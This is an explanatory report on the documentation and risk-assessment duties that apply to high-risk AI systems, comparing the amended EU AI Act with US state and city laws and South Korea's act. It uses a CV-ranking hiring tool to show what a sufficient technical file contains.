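# Documentation and independent risk assessment of high-risk AI systems: what the duties require in practice

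## What the duties are and which laws impose them

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because of its use, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers, recognising faces or controlling part of a medical device. Two of those duties apply before anyone uses the system. Under the documentation duty, the developer must write down what the system is for, what data went into it, how it works, how well it did in tests and where it tends to fail. Under the assessment duty, someone must work out what harm the system could do, check it against the legal requirements and record the result. Some laws let the developer do that check alone, while others require an outsider.

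Independent assessors need documentation because they would otherwise have to take the developer's word or reconstruct the system's history. The documentation also needs independent checking because it is the developer's account of its own product. The EU AI Act, the main European law on the subject, connects these duties. Its Article 11, as restated in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires a technical file that shows the system's compliance and gives authorities and outside assessors the information they need to judge that compliance themselves.

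The main argument for documenting and assessing a system before use, rather than after the first complaint, is that the people it harms may be unable to see the harm. An applicant whom a hiring tool ranks 300th out of 400 receives only a rejection. She sees neither the ranking nor the other 399 CVs, so she cannot tell whether the tool marks people down for career breaks. Such a pattern shows only across many applicants, and by the time enough of them have complained for a regulator to look, the tool may have ranked tens of thousands of people. Developers can also describe their data and design choices easily while they are making them, but often describe them badly two years later.

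Lawmakers already require assessments before use, although these are partly forecasts and the methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives three reasons for caution: tests often fail to measure what the assessor wants to measure, nobody can fully predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts agree little on which risks matter most.

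### One hiring tool, two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. An employer based in the EU, with an office in New York City, buys the tool and uses it in both places. Under the EU AI Act, the seller is the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The act's term "operator" covers both, along with importers, distributors and a few others.

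The act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027, a provider that brings a hiring tool to market will therefore need a technical file and a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. For hiring tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the previous year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool puts forward 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

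For the same software, New York requires an outsider to check a few ratios but doesn't require a full technical file. The EU will instead require a long technical file, without an outside check.

### Who assesses, and what the words mean

Practitioners sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product, as when the seller's engineers test the ranking tool before release. In a second-party assessment, the customer examines it. For example, the employer might run last year's applications through the tool before signing the contract. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is a body that neither made the product nor wants to use it, such as a testing firm that receives the same fee whatever it finds. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that using outsiders may reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise.

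Another set of words describes the work itself:

- An audit compares evidence with criteria that someone fixed in advance. An accountant who checks a firm's books against accounting rules is doing one.
- An evaluation measures how something behaves, with or without a pass mark. A tester might swap the names on 1,000 CVs and count how often the ranking moves.
- An inspection examines a particular item or place at a particular time, the way an engineer looks over the lift in an office block.
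- Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The seller of the hiring tool might obtain a certificate for its quality management system.
- Accreditation concerns the assessor. A national accreditation body examines a certification firm and attests that the firm is competent and impartial for a stated task.

Lawmakers use these words loosely, especially "audit". New York City's bias audit is largely an evaluation, a calculation over selection data. Under California's SB 813, a 2026 act on AI auditors, a "covered AI audit" instead examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company with excellent procedures could do well in the California audit even if its tool disadvantages women, and a company with hardly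 any procedures could publish good ratios in New York. Anyone told that a system "passed an audit" therefore needs to know what the auditor checked and against what standard.

### The law as of December 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. In July 2026, legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which distinguishes two groups. Stand-alone systems, such as the hiring tool, are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III. Their duties were to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Other systems are high-risk because they are, or form a safety component of, a product that already needs outside approval under EU product law, such as a lift or a medical device. Their duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

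Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on sale before the start date only if their design changes significantly after it. According to the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model may keep selling others of that type without new obligations. If the seller of the hiring tool brings it to market in November 2027 and does not change the design, neither the seller nor a private employer ever takes on the high-risk duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

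How much this exemption helps providers depends on what counts as a significant change, because software vendors often change their products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system, while the regulation refers to "significant changes in their designs". For a tool that is updated every month, the difference in wording could determine whether the provider has to write a file at all.

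The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU act. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in late September 2026 to endorse self-regulation, while California's governor was deciding which of the latest state bills to sign. States have passed some AI laws of their own, but these seldom require anyone to assess a hiring tool before use. Colorado passed such a requirement in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026. Connecticut chose disclosure from the start. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that its new rules on AI in employment decisions require no risk assessments and impose no internal governance duties. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", deals with decisions made after hiring. According to WilmerHale, it stops employers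 from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff.

Mandatory outside audits have spread further in areas other than hiring. Illinois passed a law that requires a yearly independent audit of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law as close to existing laws in California and New York apart from the audit. New York City already required bias audits in July 2026, and California's SB 1119 now requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, so the paper is not quite right to call the Illinois law the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

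Three further acts concern AI auditors. California's SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary, and the enacted text states that no company has to undergo an audit. A companion act, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a register of AI auditors and will bar unregistered ones from selling covered audits. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only orders a legislative commission to study whether an AI auditing framework is feasible, so WilmerHale overstates what Virginia did when it lists the state alongside California as having one.

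South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the European model. It covers "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan decisions. Under the act as it took effect, businesses that offer such systems must run a risk management plan, arrange human oversight, explain results as far as the technology allows and keep documents that prove they did so. They only have to make an effort to assess the effects on people's basic rights beforehand and to seek outside verification or certification, and the act does not make either a condition of sale. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

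| Law | Who has duties | What it requires | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone systems, including hiring | Providers and deployers | Technical file, risk management, conformity assessment | Duties start 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systems in regulated products | Providers and deployers | The same, within the product's existing approval procedure | Duties start 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers | Risk management and impact assessments | Governor signed the repeal on 14 May 2026; never took effect |
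| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Documentation, notices, human review; no impact assessment | Takes effect 1 January 2027, unless a court intervenes |
| Connecticut SB 5 (employment rules) | Businesses using AI in employment decisions | Disclosure; no risk assessment | Covers systems that go into use from 1 October 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly independent bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | City has enforced it since 5 July 2023 |
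| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Public safety framework, risk reports, yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State agency, and auditors who seek designation | Criteria for expert auditors; no duty to undergo an audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and independence rules | Register due, and ban on unregistered auditors starts, 1 January 2029 |
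| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Independent child-safety audits | Governor signed it on 10 September 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | A legislative commission | Feasibility study on auditor licensing | Report due 1 November 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Businesses offering high-impact AI | Risk management, oversight, records; impact assessment as an effort only | In force since 22 January 2026 |

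New York City's bias audit is therefore the only pre-use assessment specific to AI hiring tools that the law currently requires of the employer with offices in the EU and New York.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The European Union says it delayed the duties because companies would otherwise have had to comply before they had enough guidance. It cites late technical standards, late national authorities and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, the seller of the hiring tool has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for ranking CVs, and an authority in another member state may later disagree.

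In May 2023, the European Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the harmonised standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. If the full duties had applied from August 2026, as originally planned, providers would have had no harmonised standard to follow at that point.

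Critics can accept these reasons for the delay and still object to it, because the act lets a provider show compliance without a harmonised standard. Some of the duties also hardly depend on standards. The seller of the hiring tool can write down what the tool is for, where the training CVs came from and which groups it tested without waiting for one. The lack of standards is the strongest reason to delay duties with a technical threshold, such as accuracy and robustness, but a rather weak reason to delay the descriptive parts of the file, yet legislators postponed everything together. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities warned of the delay's effect on fundamental rights and asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

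The exemption for older systems makes the sixteen-month delay matter more, because tools that providers bring to market before the new deadline stay outside the high-risk duties until their design changes. For the people whom those tools rank, that seems worse than the delay itself. They have some protection in the meantime under EU data-protection law, which already requires an impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But that duty falls on the employer, who may know little about how the seller built the tool.

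The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are not ready. If CEN and CENELEC also miss the end of 2027, providers will have the same problem that legislators cited in 2026, and legislators will get another request for more time.

### Why Colorado repealed its act

Colorado was the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. The 2024 act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It required those who built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care and manage risks, and it required deployers to complete impact assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, Governor Jared Polis objected to a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act and soon set up a working group to revise it. Legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026. Then xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued in federal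 court to block the act, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the case was pending. Both houses passed a narrower replacement by overwhelming majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

The replacement keeps the documentation duties but drops the assessment duty, so nobody has to check beforehand whether a tool discriminates. If the employer used its ranking tool in Colorado, the seller would still have to describe the tool's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations and the instructions for human review. The employer would have to tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool. If the tool materially influenced a rejection, the employer would have to explain the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days of the rejection. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision,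 so far as that is commercially reasonable. Both companies would have to keep compliance records for three years.

Supporters of the repeal argued that the old act's duties were costly and complex. The duties covered many kinds of business, and each deployer would have needed its own risk programme. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, calls the dropped duties "burdensome" but does not quantify the burden. The argument for notices is that they directly inform the person the decision went against, whereas an impact assessment may go unread in a company's files.

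Notices reach applicants one at a time and only after a rejection, which is why lawmakers originally wanted assessment before use. A rejected applicant can point out that the tool misread her dates of employment, but the act gives her no right to have a score or prediction corrected, and the notice doesn't show how the tool treated other women. She can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law, and the new act has courts divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. But she would not have an assessment, the document most likely to help her, because the employer no longer has to write one.

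It is unclear whether Colorado's old impact assessments would have caught many faults, because the act never took effect and no assessments were produced under it. Deployers would have written them or hired someone to do so, and a company has little reason to look hard for a fault that it must then record.

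## Deciding whether a system is covered and who must assess it

Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides whether its own system is high-risk. National authorities supervise that decision but do not make it in advance. The classification also determines who carries out the conformity assessment, so a mistake can let a system avoid outside assessment or all the high-risk duties.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, contains the rules as amended in July 2026. The provider checks whether the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, whether Annex III lists its use, and whether an exception applies. These checks give different results for the CV-ranking tool, a face-recognition system that a football stadium uses to spot banned fans at the gates, and software that reads chest scans and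 marks suspected tumours.

All three count as AI systems because they infer from their input how to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. A program that only sorts applicants by the years of experience they typed into a form probably does not, in which case the act would not apply to it.

### Regulated products and their safety components

Article 6(1) makes a system high-risk if it is a product covered by an EU product law in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The chest-scan software is a medical device, and medical-device law requires an outside assessment for software above its lowest risk class, so the software is high-risk. The CV tool and the stadium system are not regulated products, but Annex III may cover them.

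Legislators narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in 2026 because the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk, according to the recitals of the amending regulation, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance do not count. In a lift, software that detects a person in the doorway is a safety component, while software that sends empty cars to busy floors normally isn't.

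The change may exempt fewer systems than it seems to, because a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The lift maker therefore has to work out what happens when the dispatching software fails, which is a small risk assessment. The exemption is clearer for AI in products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. That AI is no longer high-risk under Article 6(1).

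The label "high-risk" has little direct effect for some products. Most of the AI Act does not apply to cars, aircraft, trains or, since July 2026, machinery, which are covered by their own laws. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed there. The list of uses is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements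 and technical file.

The employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates, so it covers the CV tool. In its hiring examples, the European Commission excludes a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs, because the employer has no control over it. It also excludes a tool that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording, because that tool does not select candidates.

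The biometrics entry in Annex III covers remote identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The stadium system does this. The entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm a claimed identity, such as a turnstile that only checks a season-ticket holder's face against the photo on her account. Being listed in Annex III does not make a use lawful, so the stadium would still have to justify the face scans under data-protection law.

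Some systems fall under both Annex I and Annex III. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, for example, is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. If it is a high-risk device, the provider follows the medical-device procedure.

### The exception for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

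- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as confirming an applicant's bar membership against the official register.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished. A program that tidies the grammar of an interviewer's notes would be an example.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that searches anonymised records of past hiring for bias.
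- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating foreign-language CVs before a recruiter reads them.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exception, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. A tool that scores applicants from their CVs does this, so it cannot use the exception. The stadium system, which picks people out of a crowd so that staff can turn them away, does not seem to meet any of the four conditions.

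Some exempt systems differ only slightly from high-risk ones. The European Commission exempts a system that organises incoming CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but treats a system that searches CV databases and produces a shortlist as high-risk. A vendor could turn the first into the second by adding a "best matches" button. The Commission's entry for the CV database also contains a minor error: it describes a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. A provider that copied it would enter the wrong condition in the EU database.

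A provider that relies on the exception must write down its assessment before sale, register itself and the system in the EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request. Legislators shortened the database entry in 2026 to reduce costs. According to the amending text that the Future of Life Institute reprints, the provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. A journalist or trade union can therefore see that a vendor claims its hiring tool does a "narrow procedural task", but not the vendor's reasons.

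These duties apply only to systems with a use listed in Annex III. A provider that concludes its system is outside the annex does not have to record or register anything under these rules. A vendor with a doubtful case therefore has some reason to argue that its product isn't a recruitment tool rather than claim the exception, which would leave more for an authority to find.

### How systems end up in the wrong class

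The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there are no enforcement cases from which to judge how often providers misclassify their systems, but the draft guidelines indicate which mistakes the Commission expects.

A recruiter's power to override a ranking tool does not exempt the tool from the rules, though its vendor may assume it does. The European Commission says that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

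Vendors may also try to divide a product into modules that might each look harmless alone. For example, one module could extract skills from CVs, another could compare them with the job description and a third could display the candidates in order. The European Commission would assess the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences the decision, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that work together.

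General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. If a company presents its assistant as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable, and the assistant would be high-risk. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the assistant choosing between candidates. Read literally, this could cover many of the chatbots now on sale, so their developers have a strong reason to clearly exclude hiring in everything they publish.

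Those exclusions may shift the duties to the customer. An employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank CVs despite such an exclusion may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the intended purpose. It would then have to produce a technical file for software it did not build. The original developer normally has to supply documents and technical access, but under the amended Article 25 this does not apply to a developer that has clearly ruled out any conversion into a high-risk system. The employer could therefore have the provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this transfer happens.

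All these readings are provisional because the Commission's classification guidelines are still a draft. The act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Still, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes the draft as a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities are likely to follow. A provider that departs from the draft should probably record its reasons.

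### Who carries out the assessment

Once the provider has classified its system as high-risk, Article 43 determines the assessment procedure. For biometrics, the procedure depends on harmonised standards or on common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can write when standards are missing.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Internal control | Provider |
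| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses between internal control and outside assessment | Provider or notified body |
| Biometrics, if standards and specifications are missing or the provider does not fully apply them | Outside assessment | Notified body |
| Regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |

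A public supervisory authority, rather than a notified body, assesses a biometric system that needs outside assessment if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use it.

The seller of the CV tool uses internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, that the technical file shows the tool complies, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. This is a review of documents and processes, and the procedure itself does not require new tests. The seller then takes responsibility for compliance by signing a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool.

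A notified body checks the chest-scan software against the AI requirements, and reviews the provider's quality management system, as part of the medical-device assessment. Notified bodies that already work under product law can do these checks if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Some product laws let a manufacturer forgo outside assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

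### What harmonised standards change

A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show where the system falls short of those requirements. The presumption begins only after the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have published the standard and the EU has also cited it.

The European Parliament's timeline lists only one finished standard, which covers quality management. Even once the EU has cited it, that standard will not let the stadium system's provider choose its assessment procedure, because quality management is separate from the technical requirements that determine the choice. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider can choose only if there are standards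 for them. If the quality management standard is still the only one finished when the duties start in December 2027, the provider will need a notified body.

This makes the outside check on biometric systems partly a stopgap. Once the missing standards are available, a provider that applies them in full may assess its face-recognition system itself. The provider will then have an agreed method for measuring and documenting errors, but the system could be just as likely to confuse two faces as before.

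The Commission can adopt common specifications instead of waiting for standards if the standards bodies have missed their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable period. The deadline has passed, so what remains unclear is how long a reasonable period is. Common specifications carry the same presumption as standards but are less optional, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

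The seller of the CV tool can already plan to use one presumption that doesn't depend on a standard. Under Article 42, if a provider has trained and tested a system on data reflecting the setting where it is meant to be used, the system is presumed to meet the act's requirement that data suit that setting. This is of limited help in hiring, because records of past applications can reflect an industry accurately and still contain its old biases.

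### Systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model

When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the amended Article 75 makes the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, the sole supervisor of that system's provider. This rule does not cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, or certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

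If Google sold a CV-ranking tool built on its Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise Google, but Google would still do its own assessment of the tool. If a small software firm built the same tool on Gemini, a national authority would supervise that firm. In both cases, a national authority would still supervise the employer using the tool, unless the employer belonged to the same corporate group as the provider.

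When a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the office is responsible for it, but the Commission must assign the work to notified bodies. This mainly affects biometric systems, because regulated products mostly stay with national authorities. The provider pays the notified body directly, but the body acts for the Commission, which can withdraw the task if the work is poor. In an ordinary assessment, the provider both chooses and pays the notified body, which does not act for the Commission.

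### The dispute over self-assessment

EU law never requires an outside assessor for a stand-alone system in seven of Annex III's eight areas. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can avoid outside assessment when standards are available. A system that helps decide who gets a loan, a university place or welfare benefits can therefore reach the market before anyone outside the company has examined it.

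One argument for self-assessment is that the provider's engineers know how the system works and can correct faults when they find them, while an outside assessor has to start from the documentation. Without standards, two outside assessors might also reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool, both on reasonable grounds. Notified bodies are scarce, and small vendors could wait months for an appointment if every hiring and credit tool needed one. A provider's self-assessment is not final, because authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the documentation through those authorities.

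One objection to self-assessment is that the same company classifies the system, writes the file, judges the file and profits from the sale. An engineer who finds in the week before release that the tool ranks women lower has to tell a manager who has already promised a delivery date. Later enforcement works only if an authority has a reason to investigate, and rejected applicants seldom see evidence they could report. It is also hard to explain why a lift needs an outside check and a system for refusing welfare benefits does not, unless physical injury is the only harm serious enough to justify the cost.

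Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well internal control works, the Commission will need evidence about files that mostly stay inside companies. If authorities open a file only after a complaint, they will learn little about the rest, so they would have to inspect some at random.

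The shortage of standards and assessors is a good reason not to require outside certification of every hiring tool's entire file, but a much weaker reason to have no outside check at all. New York City already requires an independent auditor to calculate a few selection rates, and an auditor could do a similar calculation for the CV tool without a full set of European standards or a notified body.

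## Writing the technical file

The seller of the CV tool assesses its own product, so an authority that later doubts the result will have little evidence except the technical file. The seller must keep that file up to date after the sale.

*Annex IV* of the act, which the European Commission reproduces online, briefly lists nine items that every file must cover where they apply to the system. Two groups have tried to spell out what the list means for tools that judge people at work. The *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through the items one by one, and one of its two examples is a tool for employee promotions. The guide is non-binding and was written for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out the rules with officials' help. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere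 and colleagues worked with an Italian bank on a tool that screens CVs with another company's language model. They broke the act's technical requirements and Annex IV down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

Developers wrote documents of this kind before any law required them. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) traces the main ones. In a datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, a dataset's creators answer a fixed set of questions about why and how they made it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short reports on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Factsheets followed the same year and added information on safety and security. Annex IV also uses the word "datasheets", but it covers the whole system, including the people who supervise it and what the provider does after the sale.

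### Purpose, version and form of sale

Item 1 is a general description of the system. It covers the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and how it relates to earlier ones, the hardware and other software involved, the forms in which the provider sells the system, the user interface and the instructions for use.

An uninformative entry reads like an advertisement, for example "an AI-powered platform that helps HR teams find the best talent". That would describe nearly any hiring product, so nobody could use it to tell whether the provider ran the right tests or an employer misused the tool. A sufficient entry might state that version 3.2 uses CVs in English or German to rank applications for office jobs, that recruiters should read every CV before rejecting anyone, and that the provider has not tested the tool for manual jobs.

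AESIA also asks for a history that links each version of the system to the versions of its components, including open-source libraries. This is tedious to compile but useful when a library has a fault. Under "name of the provider", AESIA asks for the roles and qualifications of the people who developed the system, which Annex IV does not mention. A small firm that follows the guide to the letter will therefore write more than the law requires.

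### Design, data and tests

Item 2, by far the longest, covers how the provider built the system. It includes the development steps, the design choices and the reasons for them, the architecture, the data, the human oversight measures, any changes the provider has planned, the tests and the cybersecurity measures.

The design entry matters because two CV tools can look the same but be designed for different goals. One might score how well a CV matches the job description, while another scores how closely it resembles the CVs of people the employer hired before. The second tool will tend to copy past recruiters' preferences. The description "Uses advanced machine learning to assess candidate fit" would fit both tools. Punzi and colleagues instead ask which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. As evidence, they suggest the prompts the tool sends to the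 language model, and ablation tests, in which developers remove one attribute from a CV, such as the name of a university, and measure how much the score changes.

The provider must also record trade-offs between requirements. In AESIA's other example, a system that grants public aid, the provider decided that wrongly refusing a family was worse than wrongly approving one, so it accepted slightly more wrong approvals and recorded the reason and the consequences. The seller of the CV tool faces a similar choice between sending recruiters some unsuitable applicants and losing some suitable ones.

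Providers often write only that a system was "trained on a large and diverse dataset", which is not enough. A sufficient entry identifies each dataset, where it came from, how the provider selected and labelled it, and what the provider removed. AESIA wants the provider to explain what each internal label means, how it treated missing values and why it deleted each outlier, and to include a sample of the deleted data. These details can determine how the tool treats people. For example, if the software records a two-year career break as missing data, it may ignore the gap, but if it records two years of zero experience, it may mark the applicant down. That choice affects parents and carers, perhaps without the programmer realising it.

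Punzi and colleagues' tool uses the language model without further training, so their data questions concern the test data. These include which languages the tool supports, how the provider checked any translation, and who labelled the test CVs and with what expertise.

Annex IV requires test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, so a slide stating that the system passed bias testing is not enough. According to AESIA, each record should also identify the versions of the data and the system.

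### Limits and metrics

Item 3 concerns how the provider monitors and controls the system, and especially what the system does badly. It covers overall accuracy, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, human oversight and expected input.

A sufficient entry for the CV tool might report that, in a test on 1,200 past applications, the tool put 86% of the applicants recruiters had judged suitable in the top quarter of its ranking, but only 74% of the suitable applicants with a career break. It might add that the tool often reads two-column CVs in the wrong order and loses part of the work history. An entry such as "The system is highly accurate, but users should exercise judgement" is too vague to be useful. AESIA also expects minimum acceptable values, and a way to notify people of a possible shutdown if the provider can't guarantee those values.

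Lucaj and colleagues give a real example of a candid entry, for a model that finds a person's outline in a photograph so that a clothing shop can recommend sizes. The documentation reports that the model does equally well across genders and skin tones but measurably worse for some body shapes. It adds that even for those shapes, the average error is smaller than that of a trained person measuring a body. Developers who use the model learn that they should probably test their whole product for the same weakness, since small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of a system.

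Item 4 requires the provider to explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and 20 are suitable. A tool that rejected all 400 would be right about 380, an accuracy of 95%. A more useful metric is the share of the 20 suitable applicants who appear among the 40 CVs the recruiter will read. That share doesn't show whether men and women do equally well, so the provider also needs a separate measure, such as the impact ratio. An entry that only defines accuracy, or notes that it is an industry standard, doesn't meet the requirement.

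### The five remaining items

The other items are shorter, partly because they refer to work that the provider does elsewhere.

| Item | Sufficient entry for the CV tool | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Risk management | Each risk to applicants, the measure against it, and the residual risk | A company-wide policy that never mentions CVs |
| 6. Changes over the life cycle | Date, reason, content and test results for each version | "Bug fixes and performance improvements" |
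| 7. Standards applied | The harmonised standards and the parts used, or the provider's own solution for each requirement | "Aligned with international best practice" |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A signed, dated copy that identifies this tool | An unsigned template, or the declaration for another product |
| 9. Post-market plan | Which data employers send back, how often, and what result triggers action | "We monitor performance continuously" |

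AESIA illustrates item 6 with its promotion tool. Two large customers, an insurer and a bank, complain that the tool is slow, so the provider updates some libraries, lets the tool process data in parallel and changes the interface. The provider's record of the update gives the date, the customers' reasons and the technical changes. Although these changes seem purely technical, the provider also had to revise several parts of the file, including the instructions and the test procedures, and the record lists them all.

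Item 7 will be long for early providers because they will have few harmonised standards to cite. They may have more help with item 9, since *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists a voluntary template for post-market monitoring among the Commission's guidelines.

### Instructions for the employer, and ten years of storage

The employer receives the instructions for use, not the whole file. Article 13 requires these instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended act lists their contents: the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or harm people's rights, the human oversight measures, the planned changes, the maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

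The employer is legally required to follow these instructions when using the tool, and must also draw on them for its own data-protection impact assessment. A recruiter needs to know, for instance, whether a score of 80 means an applicant is twice as suitable as one who scores 40, or only that she ranks higher. AESIA recommends including examples of cases where the system tends to fail and a warning about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

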